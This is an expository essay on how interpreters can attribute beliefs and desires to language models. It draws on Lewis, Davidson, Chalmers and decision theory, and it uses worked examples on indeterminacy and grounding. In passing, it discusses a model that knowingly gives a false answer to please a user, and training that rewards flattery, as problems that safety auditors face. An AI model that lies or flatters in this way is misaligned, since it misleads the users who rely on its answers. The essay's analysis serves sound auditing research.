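# Attributing beliefs and desires to language models from their behaviour and their links to the world

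## What beliefs and desires are, and what an interpreter can observe

People who test language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe their results in terms of beliefs and desires. A typical safety finding might be that a model "knew the answer was false and said it anyway." Readers understand this easily because they explain each other's behaviour in the same terms every day. The wording also matters in practice, because a developer would take different steps to stop a model from making mistakes than to stop it from lying.

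For the sentence to be true, the model must have believed that the answer was false, since philosophers mostly treat knowledge as a kind of belief. "Said it anyway" adds an intention to give the answer despite that belief, and normally a desire that the answer served, such as a desire to please the user. A single entity must also have had both the belief and the intention when the answer was given. If one entity had the belief and another had the intention, the finding is wrong even if both were real.

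### Attitudes and their degrees

Belief, desire and intention are propositional attitudes, which are stances that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard form of an attitude report as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life".

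A report about a language model can go wrong in any of the three places. The philosopher David Chalmers focuses on the last two in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He points out that an AI system can believe that a war has broken out without having war as a goal. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active inside a system also doesn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", because the concepts are equally active in both.

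Both belief and desire come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), usually interpreted in terms of betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. She should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. A person may have a higher credence in something she doesn't plainly believe than in something she does. For example, someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as unsettled, yet simply believe, with a lower credence, that her son is at school.

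Utility is the corresponding number for desire: how strongly a person prefers an outcome to others. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so only comparisons between utilities carry information. Decision theory joins the two numbers in a rule for action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the possible circumstances, of the credence in each circumstance times the utility of acting that way in it:

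EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

A rational agent picks an action for which this sum is highest. Suppose a woman has credence 0.3 in rain. She gives utility 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. Carrying the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she carries it. If she minded getting soaked less, and gave it a utility of 5, leaving the umbrella would be worth 8.5 and she would leave it. She would also leave it if she still gave getting soaked a utility of 0 but had a credence of only 0.1 in rain, because leaving it would then be worth 9. An observer who sees her walk out without an umbrella cannot tell from that alone whether she thinks rain is unlikely or does not much mind getting wet.

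A chatbot that gives a false answer poses the same difficulty. It may have a high credence in the answer, or it may have a low credence in the answer and a high utility for the user's approval. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second explanation fits the finding.

### How a language model works

A language model is a very large network of arithmetic operations. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A surrounding program produces all of a chatbot's text by repeatedly picking one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and running the network again.

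The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out random. Developers then run the network on a huge amount of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the network gives "Paris" a high probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

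This first stage yields a program that continues a text in whatever way fits it, so developers train it further with sample conversations and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chalmers observes that this process rewards true answers, though imperfectly. It also rewards flattery when the scorers prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

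Developers normally leave the weights unchanged once a model is in use. The activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular text, change from moment to moment. That text sits in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the network can take into account at one time. The window usually holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far (including the model's own replies) and any documents the user has supplied. An instance is the weights together with one particular text in the context window. A company can run many instances of the same weights at once, and what happens in one conversation does not affect another unless a person or program copies text from one to the other.

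Philosophers distinguish "occurrent" beliefs, which are active in the mind, from standing beliefs, which are stored and ready for use. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and the rest of the time it is a standing belief. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. The match with language models is fairly good but not exact, because a fact that the user mentioned ten minutes earlier is not stored permanently in either place. It stays in the context window until the conversation ends.

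The distinction makes "the model knew" ambiguous. The weights may be enough to produce the right answer to most wordings of a question, which would support attributing a standing belief, but that belief may not have been active when the model gave the false answer. Similarly, people who accidentally call a new colleague by her predecessor's name know the right name, but they aren't lying.

### The interpreter's problem

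To attribute beliefs to a language model, we have to get from facts about its weights, activations and text to facts about what it believes. Philosophers posed the same problem for human beings long before language models existed. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of each particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what causes what inside him. We start out knowing nothing about what he believes, what he desires or what his words mean, and the problem is to work these out from the physical facts.

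Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than setting a practical task. He assumes that the physical facts determine the mental ones as far as anything does, so two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in their beliefs. The interpreter gets from the physical facts to the mental ones by using principles about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to the senses and to behaviour. Lewis takes these principles from common sense and holds that they define the concepts. A set of states counts as a person's beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to these principles.

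Lewis lists six principles for interpreting a person, Karl. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis would spell out in terms of maximizing expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis refines this to allow for error, so the interpreter also ascribes to Karl the mistakes we would have made given his evidence and training. Applied to a language model, the refined principle would count against concluding too quickly that the model is dishonest. If a model repeats a popular misconception found in its training text, the charitable reading is that it believes the misconception.

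The other four concern language. The interpreter should take Karl to be party to a convention of speaking truthfully. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules. His beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. And they should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. That exception is serious for safety work, because the interpreter must rule out a motive to deceive before reading a speaker's beliefs off his words, and a motive itself consists of beliefs and desires.

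Lewis prefers to get round this by starting with behaviour of every kind, working out the beliefs and desires that make sense of it, and only then assigning meanings to words. Karl raises his arm, eats and crosses the road, which gives an interpreter plenty of non-verbal behaviour to start from, but a chatbot does almost nothing except write. Models that run code or operate other software do more, but their actions also start as generated text, and the interpreter has much less non-verbal behaviour to compare with the words than with Karl.

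Lewis later argued, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that the right interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for Karl's kind, even if it fits Karl himself badly. In a mass-produced pocket calculator, for example, a certain hardware state stores a certain number in register 17. Lewis says the state still counts as storing that number in a defective calculator where it has different effects, because that is what it normally does in calculators of that model. He admits that the relevant kind may be unclear, and for language models it is very unclear. It might be all instances of one set of weights, or all models produced by a similar training process.

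Donald Davidson, who gave radical interpretation its name in 1973, allows the interpreter much less. His interpreter has no access to Karl's insides and works from what a speaker says and does in observable surroundings. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson rules out detailed prior knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out belief and meaning together. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does allow the interpreter to know one thing beyond bare behaviour, namely which sentences the speaker holds true on which occasions. If the speaker repeatedly holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, the interpreter can conjecture that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. To do so, she charitably assumes that the speaker believes what is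 plain to see.

For a language model, this concession grants what is in question, namely whether the model holds true the sentences it produces. A model will write a villain's speech or argue a side on request, and neither output shows that it holds the sentences true. A lie is by definition a sentence that the speaker does not hold true. Lewis separately objects that Davidson's method gives too much weight to language as an expression of belief and too little to other behaviour that expresses it.

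Chalmers sorts these projects by the facts they start from. Davidson's is behavioural interpretation and Lewis's is physical interpretation. AI has introduced a third, computational interpretation, which starts from a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment, and solves for its attitudes. The environment belongs on the list because, on the most popular theories, what a state is about depends partly on what it connects to outside the system. (Philosophers and AI researchers discuss that connection under the name of grounding.)

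An outside auditor who can only send questions to a model and read the replies is close to the position of Davidson's interpreter, but doesn't share surroundings with the speaker, such as rain they can both see. The developer, who holds the weights and can record every activation, is in a position that Lewis thought of as imaginary. Chalmers regards this near-complete access as a head start. The developer still has to work out the model's beliefs from billions of numbers, and nobody yet has a complete theory of which numbers amount to which belief.

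### What gives a state its content

There are partial theories, and Chalmers finds that most of them rely on one or both of two conditions. According to the information condition, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant circumstances, which might be those of evolution or training. For example, certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge of a particular orientation is in view, and did so in the environment where the animal's ancestors evolved, so by this condition they represent edges of that orientation.

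Under the use condition, a state represents what it makes the system act on or towards. If researchers amplify the activity of one unit in a network and the system begins to talk about cats or seek them out, they have some evidence that the unit represents cats. The classic version for desire is roughly that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

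Neither correlation nor use seems sufficient alone to determine what an internal state represents. Correlation works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which do not trigger a detector as a visual edge does. How the system uses the state is a better guide to abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Many theorists therefore combine the two conditions, and it is sensible to require both of safety findings too. An internal signal that tracks whether a statement is false might not affect what the model goes on to say, and it would then be poor evidence that the model acted on what it knew.

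These conditions reflect a disagreement over what beliefs and desires are. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. Its best-known defenders are Davidson and Daniel Dennett. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Dennett's version with a woman, Heddy, who boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. A purely physical description of these movements would not show what they have in common, which is that they all make sense if she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having that belief is just behaving in a pattern of that sort. He accepts that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.

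Representationalists hold that a system believes a proposition only if it has an internal state that carries that content and plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for reasoning and for planning how to get what the system wants. Most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The view has trouble explaining beliefs that nobody seems to store. For example, a person who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Representationalists usually answer that such beliefs are implicit, meaning that the person can quickly derive them from a belief they do store.

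A case from *AI Wellbeing* (2025) illustrates the difference between the two views. Park and colleagues built language agents, programs that surround a language model with a written memory and a planning routine, and gave one of them an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An interpretationist would ask whether the agent's behaviour as a whole is what one would predict of somebody who wanted to hold the party, while a representationalist would ask what the stored description does. The description does have an effect in these agents, because the program uses the agent's goals to determine whether a new observation deserves attention. Interpretationists and representationalists could therefore both attribute the desire to this agent. They would be more likely to disagree about a model that contains a usable record of the right answer and never acts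 on it, or one that behaves throughout as if it had a goal that no researcher can find inside it.

Some people will object that a language model cannot believe anything because it has no mind. Chalmers proposes to avoid this objection by using "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. This is a reasonable way to let research continue, but it sets a much lower standard for having an attitude, and a safety researcher who reports that a model lied is claiming more than anyone would claim of a thermostat.

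So it is still unsettled whether a language model's attitudes are determinate, meaning that all the facts about it are compatible with only one set of beliefs and desires rather than several conflicting sets. It is also unsettled what evidence, from behaviour or from inside the network, would justify attributing a particular belief or desire to it. Auditors cannot wait for philosophers to agree on these questions, and in the meantime they need to know when to rely on such attributions and how to word them.

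## How far behaviour settles what a system believes and wants

Auditors can usually see far more of what a language model does than of why it does it, so it matters how much behaviour alone can establish. The belief-desire-action principle they rely on starts from the use condition for desire, on which a system wants what its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. Stalnaker (1984) gives the matching condition for belief in *Inquiry*: to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. By this test, a woman who takes an umbrella to stay dry believes it may rain.

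The principle explains desire in terms of belief and belief in terms of desire, so on its own it gives an interpreter nowhere to start. An interpreter who already knows one can work out the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the example of a dog and some unattended food. We can be confident that a dog wants food, so where it goes shows where it thinks the food is. With an AI system, researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and must infer both from its actions alone.

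Dennett avoids this problem by assuming that the system is rational. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. The interpreter works out which beliefs, and then which desires, a rational agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. This works well for a chess computer, which ought to know where the pieces are and to want to win. A chatbot's purpose is to help its users, so the interpreter would credit it with a desire to help and would probably predict most of its replies correctly. But an auditor looking for a hidden desire can't begin by assuming that the model wants what its developer intended.

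Davidson faced a similar difficulty with language, and *Belief and the basis of meaning* draws on decision theory to deal with it. A speaker holds a sentence true because of both what it means and what she believes, just as a choice results from a credence and a utility together. Charity, as in the "Es regnet" case, lets the interpreter hold belief constant while working out meaning.

Davidson later tried to show how the interpreter could find out which sentences a speaker holds true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe his method in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. For many pairs of sentences, the interpreter observes which one the speaker would rather have true. From the pattern of these preferences, she identifies a connective meaning "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". She can then use decision theory to recover the speaker's credences and utilities.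 Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find the first step puzzling, since it is unclear how the interpreter could tell whether the speaker picks a sentence because they want it to be true or because they believe it.

### Two interpreters who predict the same choices

Suppose a system reads a patient's records and either alerts a doctor or does nothing. An alert about a healthy patient is a false alarm, and silence about an ill one is a missed case. Correct decisions carry no penalty. Two interpreters watch the system and explain its behaviour differently.

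| | Interpreter A | Interpreter B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the patient is ill | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of a missed case | 9 | 3 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Expected cost of an alert | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

Both interpreters predict an alert, since doing nothing has the higher expected cost. If the hospital makes false alarms three times as bad, the expected cost of an alert rises to 2.4 in both accounts, and both interpreters predict that the system will do nothing. Their predictions also match if either cost is multiplied by any other factor, because both accounts start with the same expected costs and multiply them by the same number.

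New evidence doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. If a blood test comes back negative, a result that healthy patients get three times as often as ill ones, the standard rule for updating credences lowers the credence that the patient is ill from 0.2 to about 0.08 on A and from 0.6 to about 0.33 on B. With the original costs, doing nothing then has three-quarters of the expected cost of an alert on both accounts, so both predict silence.

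Offering the system bets would not show whether A or B is right. If a dollar is worth the same to the system whether or not the patient is ill, then on A's account it should prefer a bet that pays a dollar if the patient is healthy, and on B's account one that pays a dollar if the patient is ill. But B can say that a dollar is worth a third as much to the system as A assumes when the patient is ill, and twice as much when the patient is healthy. The bet on illness is then worth 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and the bet on health is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, the same as on A's account.

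The trick works in general. Take any account that explains a system's choices by credences Cr and utilities U, and choose any other credences Cr′ that give some chance to the same circumstances. Then define new utilities:

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) × Cr(s) / Cr′(s)

The new account leaves every product of credence and utility unchanged, so every action has the same expected utility and the account predicts the same choices. Choices therefore do not fix credences unless we limit how utility may vary with the state of the world.

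Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a single set of credences from an agent's preferences, but it assumes that some prizes are worth the same in all circumstances. If we treat different prizes as the constant ones, we get different credences from the same preferences. Money is a reasonable, if imperfect, choice for people. A language model doesn't spend money, and it is hard to say what could play the same role for it.

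The difference matters when an investigator has to write a finding. Suppose false alarms are three times as bad, the system does nothing, and the patient turns out to be ill. On B's account, the system thought the patient was probably ill but kept quiet because it minded false alarms so much. On A's account, it thought the patient was probably well. An investigator who reports that the system "suspected an illness and said nothing" has chosen B's account, though the system's choices give her no reason to prefer it.

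### What stays open in Lewis's and Davidson's accounts

Lewis and Davidson both relied on a theory by Richard Jeffrey that does not use constant prizes. Jeffrey gives every proposition a utility, which is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is. Ethan Bolker proved that, for any preferences that satisfy certain axioms, there are credences and utilities of this kind that produce them. But as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, the preferences fix only the products of credence and utility.

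Wolfgang Schwarz gives the formula in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*. If credences C and utilities V fit an agent's preferences, with the utility of a certainty set at 0, then for suitable constants k so do:

C′(X) = C(X) × (1 + kV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) × (1 + k) / (1 + kV(X))

Suppose an agent is waiting for a vote in which a bill may be amended, passed or rejected. One interpreter gives the agent credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in these outcomes, with utilities of 0, 1 and −1. Setting k = 0.5 in the formula gives credences of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, with utilities of 0, 1 and −3. The agent's preferences are the same on both accounts, even between combinations such as "amended or passed" and "amended or rejected". But on the first account the agent thinks the bill is more likely to be amended than passed, and on the second it thinks the opposite.

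Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem of this kind falls short of what the interpretationist needs in at least one of three ways. Some theorems, including Bolker's, leave the agent's beliefs open. Others settle the beliefs only if the agent's preferences meet conditions that no actual person satisfies. For example, Jeffrey's theory would settle which propositions the agent thinks more likely if for every prospect there were another that the agent liked better, but few people have such unlimited desires. A theorem may also require information about the agent that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts alone.

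For Davidson, the problem also affects translation. Suppose a speaker holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above about 0.5. If her choices fit credences of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, and fit the reverse equally well, the interpreter can't tell which of the two she holds true. Charity requires translating her words so that as many as possible of the sentences she holds true come out true. Without knowing which sentences those are, the interpreter can't tell which translation is the most charitable.

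W. V. O. Quine had reached a related conclusion about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist hears a speaker use the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because neither is ever present without the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "same", and she could always adjust that translation so that the answer fits either meaning. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, and that there would be no further fact about which was correct.

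### When indeterminacy matters

Davidson accepted that there may be no fact of the matter about what someone means. He thought this was as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade in stating a temperature. Some indeterminacy is like that. If interpreter A doubled both her costs, to 18 and 2, she would describe the same system in different units. The difference between A and B is harder to dismiss, because B claims the system thinks illness more likely than not and A denies it. In a draft paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Edward Elliott likewise holds that representations that determine the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent.

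Lewis allowed for less indeterminacy than Davidson. He thought some people's attitudes really are unsettled, such as a compulsive thief's confused desires, and that a correct interpretation should leave them unsettled. If the principles of interpretation left much more open than that, he would conclude that we had not yet found them all.

The most serious cases for safety are those in which two accounts of a system's beliefs and desires fit everything it has done so far but predict different behaviour in future. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how this can happen even when the observer knows exactly what the system is trying to achieve, and the system has correctly learned the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed. The observer is then uncertain only about what the system believes would happen under other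 conditions.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called old and new. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which have good blood pressure. The old treatment works for 40% of all patients and the new one for 60%, so the AI should prefer the new one. The AI must then choose for patients who also take a second drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the observations equally well. On the first, the old treatment would work for 20% of these patients and the new one for 80%. On the second, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose the new treatment if it believed the first model and the old treatment if it believed the second, and nobody can tell from its past behaviour which one it believes.

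In the example, among the 40% of patients who have good blood pressure anyway, the new treatment works for all and the old one for half. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond with the second drug. If the old treatment would work for all of them and the new one for none, the old treatment would work for 80% of patients overall and the new one for 40%. In the opposite case, the new treatment would work for 100% and the old one for 20%. An observer therefore can't rule out either choice.

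Bellot and colleagues prove that comparing a worst case with a best case in this way gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting. Roughly, the more common the new conditions were in the original setting, the more the observer can rule out. An auditor who has tested a model widely can therefore be fairly confident about situations like those in the tests, but much less confident about situations the tests didn't cover, even if every test result fitted the same attribution. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone does not show whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

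### Attempts to narrow the choice

Charity is the obvious way to choose between A and B. Suppose that one in five patients with records like these is ill, and that developers trained the system on thousands of such cases. The evidence then supports a credence of 0.2, so the charitable interpreter chooses A. But to apply the principle, she must know what evidence the system has and how it weighs that evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that both are facts about the system's mind, which she is supposed to be working out. They add that people with different beliefs and desires would disagree about which interpretation was the most charitable.

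Charity has a further drawback in safety work, because it counts against B's account for attributing a mistake to the system. The system might really overestimate the risk of illness and care too little about missed cases, as B says, and an auditor would want to know that. Lewis's version of charity allows for the mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence and training, but language models also make mistakes that no person would make.

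An interpreter could instead look for the simplest account that covers the most behaviour. If the same system also decided which patients to send for a scan, A might explain both sets of decisions with a single penalty for a missed case, while B needed a different penalty for each. That would be a good reason to prefer A, provided that the system cares equally about missed cases in both tasks. Simplicity is little help within a single task, because penalties of 9 and 1 are no simpler than penalties of 3 and 2.

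Lewis also thought that some properties are more natural than others and that interpreters should prefer contents built from natural ones. For example, everything people have said and done about emeralds so far fits both the belief that they are green and the belief that they are "grue", meaning green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Green is the more natural property, so we should attribute the first belief. But this preference doesn't help us choose between A and B, because both attribute attitudes about illness, which is natural enough, and they differ only in their numbers. Schwarz similarly suspects, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, that the indeterminacy that worried Lewis is different from the one that Bolker's theorem leaves.

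Facts about a system's internal workings are more promising. If an engineer found that the system stored the number 0.2, raised or lowered it as evidence came in, and multiplied it by a separately stored 9, then A would be right and B wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach and evaluates an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs rather than the true state of its environment. An agent that walks into a dead end may look as if it doesn't care about reaching the exit, when it actually wants to get there but is mistaken about the layout.

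The internal facts may not settle the matter, though. A network trained only to make good decisions might compute 1.8 and 0.8 directly and never represent the probability or the costs separately. In that case, nothing the engineer could examine would favour A over B. Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief and desire require both internal representations and suitable dispositions to act. They regard the evidence that language models have such dispositions as suggestive but not decisive.

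Stalnaker's own solution is to extend his account to consider what a belief indicates, as well as the actions it would lead to. In his view, we believe a proposition when we are in a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only if the proposition were true, and because it was true. This addition rules out interpretations that fit an agent's actions but ignore what its internal states respond to. It also allows for mistaken beliefs, because under poor conditions the same state can occur when the proposition is false.

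His definition concerns plain belief, but we might try to extend it to credence. If one in five of the patients who put the system into a certain state under good conditions were ill, that would support A's figure of 0.2. But a system that was overconfident even under good conditions would then count as having accurate credences, because we would define its credences by the actual frequencies. We would also need to say which conditions count as good for a language model, whose states respond to text about patients and not to the patients themselves. The same question arises for causal theories of content.

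### Whether there is a single record to recover

Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually be able to log an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes as they occur. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a philosophy conference abstract, uses Quine's and Davidson's arguments against this idea. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy all the constraints on interpretation equally well, there is no unique sequence of thoughts to recover, and the log would depend on choices the interpreter made in advance. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

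This is a good argument against anyone who thinks behaviour and rationality are the only constraints. It is weaker against Chalmers, who would also use a network's weights and activations, its environment and what its states correlate with. Those facts may still allow several interpretations, but the log need not be arbitrary, because it could record only what all the acceptable interpretations share. A and B, for example, agree that the system thinks the patient may be ill and that it minds a missed case more than a false alarm.

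How much the log contained would depend on which interpretations we could exclude. A third interpreter might give the system a credence of 0.9 that the patient is ill, a loss of 2 for a missed case and a loss of 8 for a false alarm. The expected losses are again 1.8 for not raising an alarm and 0.8 for raising one, but on this interpretation the system minds false alarms more than missed cases. Unless we have grounds for rejecting this interpretation, the log can no longer include even the claim that the system minds missed cases more.

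### Quasi-beliefs

Many people doubt that language models have real beliefs, whichever interpretation of their behaviour fits best. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests a way to set that doubt aside. A system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of a system that believes it. Quasi-desire is defined in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself like this, but Chalmers only stipulates the meaning of a new word. Someone who thinks that real belief requires more than the right behaviour can still agree that a model has quasi-beliefs.

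Quasi-beliefs can explain behaviour much as beliefs do. If a model quasi-believes that a particular solution is the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, we can expect it to give that solution, other things being equal. Researchers can therefore discuss whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Windows or Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without arguing about whether it has a mind.

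The most common objection is that the term covers too much. Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map qualifies, since we can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain layout and wanting to travel around it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, adds ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, which one could describe as having a quasi-desire to know more about its user. He thinks that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in more than degree, and that the concept of quasi-belief doesn't capture this difference.

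Judged by behaviour alone, thermostats also seem to have beliefs and desires. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, with a chess engine that plans many moves ahead and a human who chooses and revises goals over years. It calls for mathematical definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none.

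The objection is not decisive, because Chalmers does not use quasi-belief to separate things with minds from things without them. He also requires an interpretation to help predict further behaviour in a wide range of cases. Interpreting ELIZA as wanting to know more about a user fails this requirement, because we would then expect it to remember the answers and notice when two of them conflicted, and it doesn't. A thermostat meets the requirement easily, but only because it has so little behaviour to predict, and a description of its wiring would work just as well. With a language model, an attributed belief can give us many successful predictions, and we have no comparably short description to use instead. That makes the attribution worth making, though it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are real.

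DeVita thinks the vocabulary itself is a mistake, because words such as "believe" and "know" suggest that AI systems have the same kinds of psychological state as living things. In his view, adding "quasi" leaves explanations that are psychological in name only. He proposes describing a system with diagrams of how information flows from a query, through what the system has stored, to an output. For something like belief, the diagram includes a certainty between 0 and 1, and for something like desire, it includes a ranking of possible outputs relative to a goal. These descriptions are more neutral, but they don't avoid the difficulty about A and B. The certainty and the ranking look very much like credence and utility under other names, and someone still has to find out what they are.

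*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that because belief, desire and knowledge need not involve anything as demanding as consciousness, people's natural tendency to attribute them to language models is some evidence that the attributions are true. Further facts could overturn this evidence. For example, if an answer that seemed to show understanding turned out to be a memorised phrase, we should withdraw the attribution. The paper recommends much more caution about attributing conscious experience.

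Congdon also objects that a model's apparent beliefs are too unstable to count. If a user asks it to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he thinks this shows a prediction about a particular context, not a psychological state. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to interpret a model as having quasi-beliefs. A model may lack them on subjects where its behaviour is inconsistent and still have many others, and he thinks experience with current models suggests that the consistent core is fairly large.

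The villain example is weaker than it looks. An actor's lines don't show that his beliefs have changed, and an interpreter can likewise say that the model produces the villain's speech because it quasi-desires to do what the user asked. If this interpretation is right, the model should, for instance, answer factual questions normally once the user ends the game. If it kept giving the villain's answers afterwards, or changed its answers whenever a question was slightly reworded, Congdon's description would be better. Only testing can settle how large the consistent core is, and the experiments that try to fit a single latent belief to many of a model's answers attempt this directly.

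Even a large core would not be enough to choose between A and B. Both interpretations make sense of what the diagnostic system does, so by Chalmers's definition it seems to have a quasi-credence of 0.2 and also one of 0.6, unless one scheme of interpretation is more appropriate than the other. An investigator who writes that the system "quasi-believed that the patient was probably ill" avoids the objection that software has no mind, but she still needs evidence that rules out A's interpretation.

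## Whether a model trained only on text can have beliefs about the world

Interpreters A and B disagreed about how likely the diagnostic system thought illness was, but they both took its beliefs to be about the patient. The system only reads records, so another interpreter could say that its beliefs are only about records, for instance that this one resembles the ones doctors later marked "ill". A language model trained only on text raises the same doubt on nearly every subject. When it writes that a river has flooded, it might believe something about the river, something about what people write, or nothing at all. An investigator who reports that the model "knew the town was under water" is right only if the model's belief is about the town.

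### The argument from missing senses

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He answered that a symbol such as "red" gets its meaning through a sensory connection to red things. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued similarly that a system that learns only from the form of language can't connect what it says to the world. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, turns this line of thought into an argument with two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them. If both are true, language models do not think. Since Chalmers counts believing and desiring as thinking, they would have no beliefs or desires either.

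Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers finds three elements in the ordinary idea: input from the outside world, rich sensory experience, and analog representation, as in pictures rather than sentences. He counts anything with at least one of these as a sense. Text comes into a language model from outside, so the first premise is false by this standard. A critic could rescue it by requiring sensory experience, but the second premise would then mean that nothing can think without such experience, which is harder to defend.

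Chalmers argues against the second premise by describing a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created in mid-air with his sight blocked and his limbs held apart, who would perceive nothing and still be certain that he existed. Avicenna's man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, an AI system with no senses that begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

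This system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise, such as a discovery that every thought depends on some hidden process that needs the senses. He looks at five theories that could supply such a reason and finds that the evidence supports only a weak version of each. Having the concept of red may well require visual experience, but having the concept of two is much less likely to. Some thinking may involve the body or external tools, but that doesn't mean all thinking does. Critics can object that imagining something is poor evidence that it could exist, and Chalmers accepts that his case is far from conclusive. Still, anyone who defends the second premise needs evidence about all possible thinkers, and psychologists have studied only human ones.

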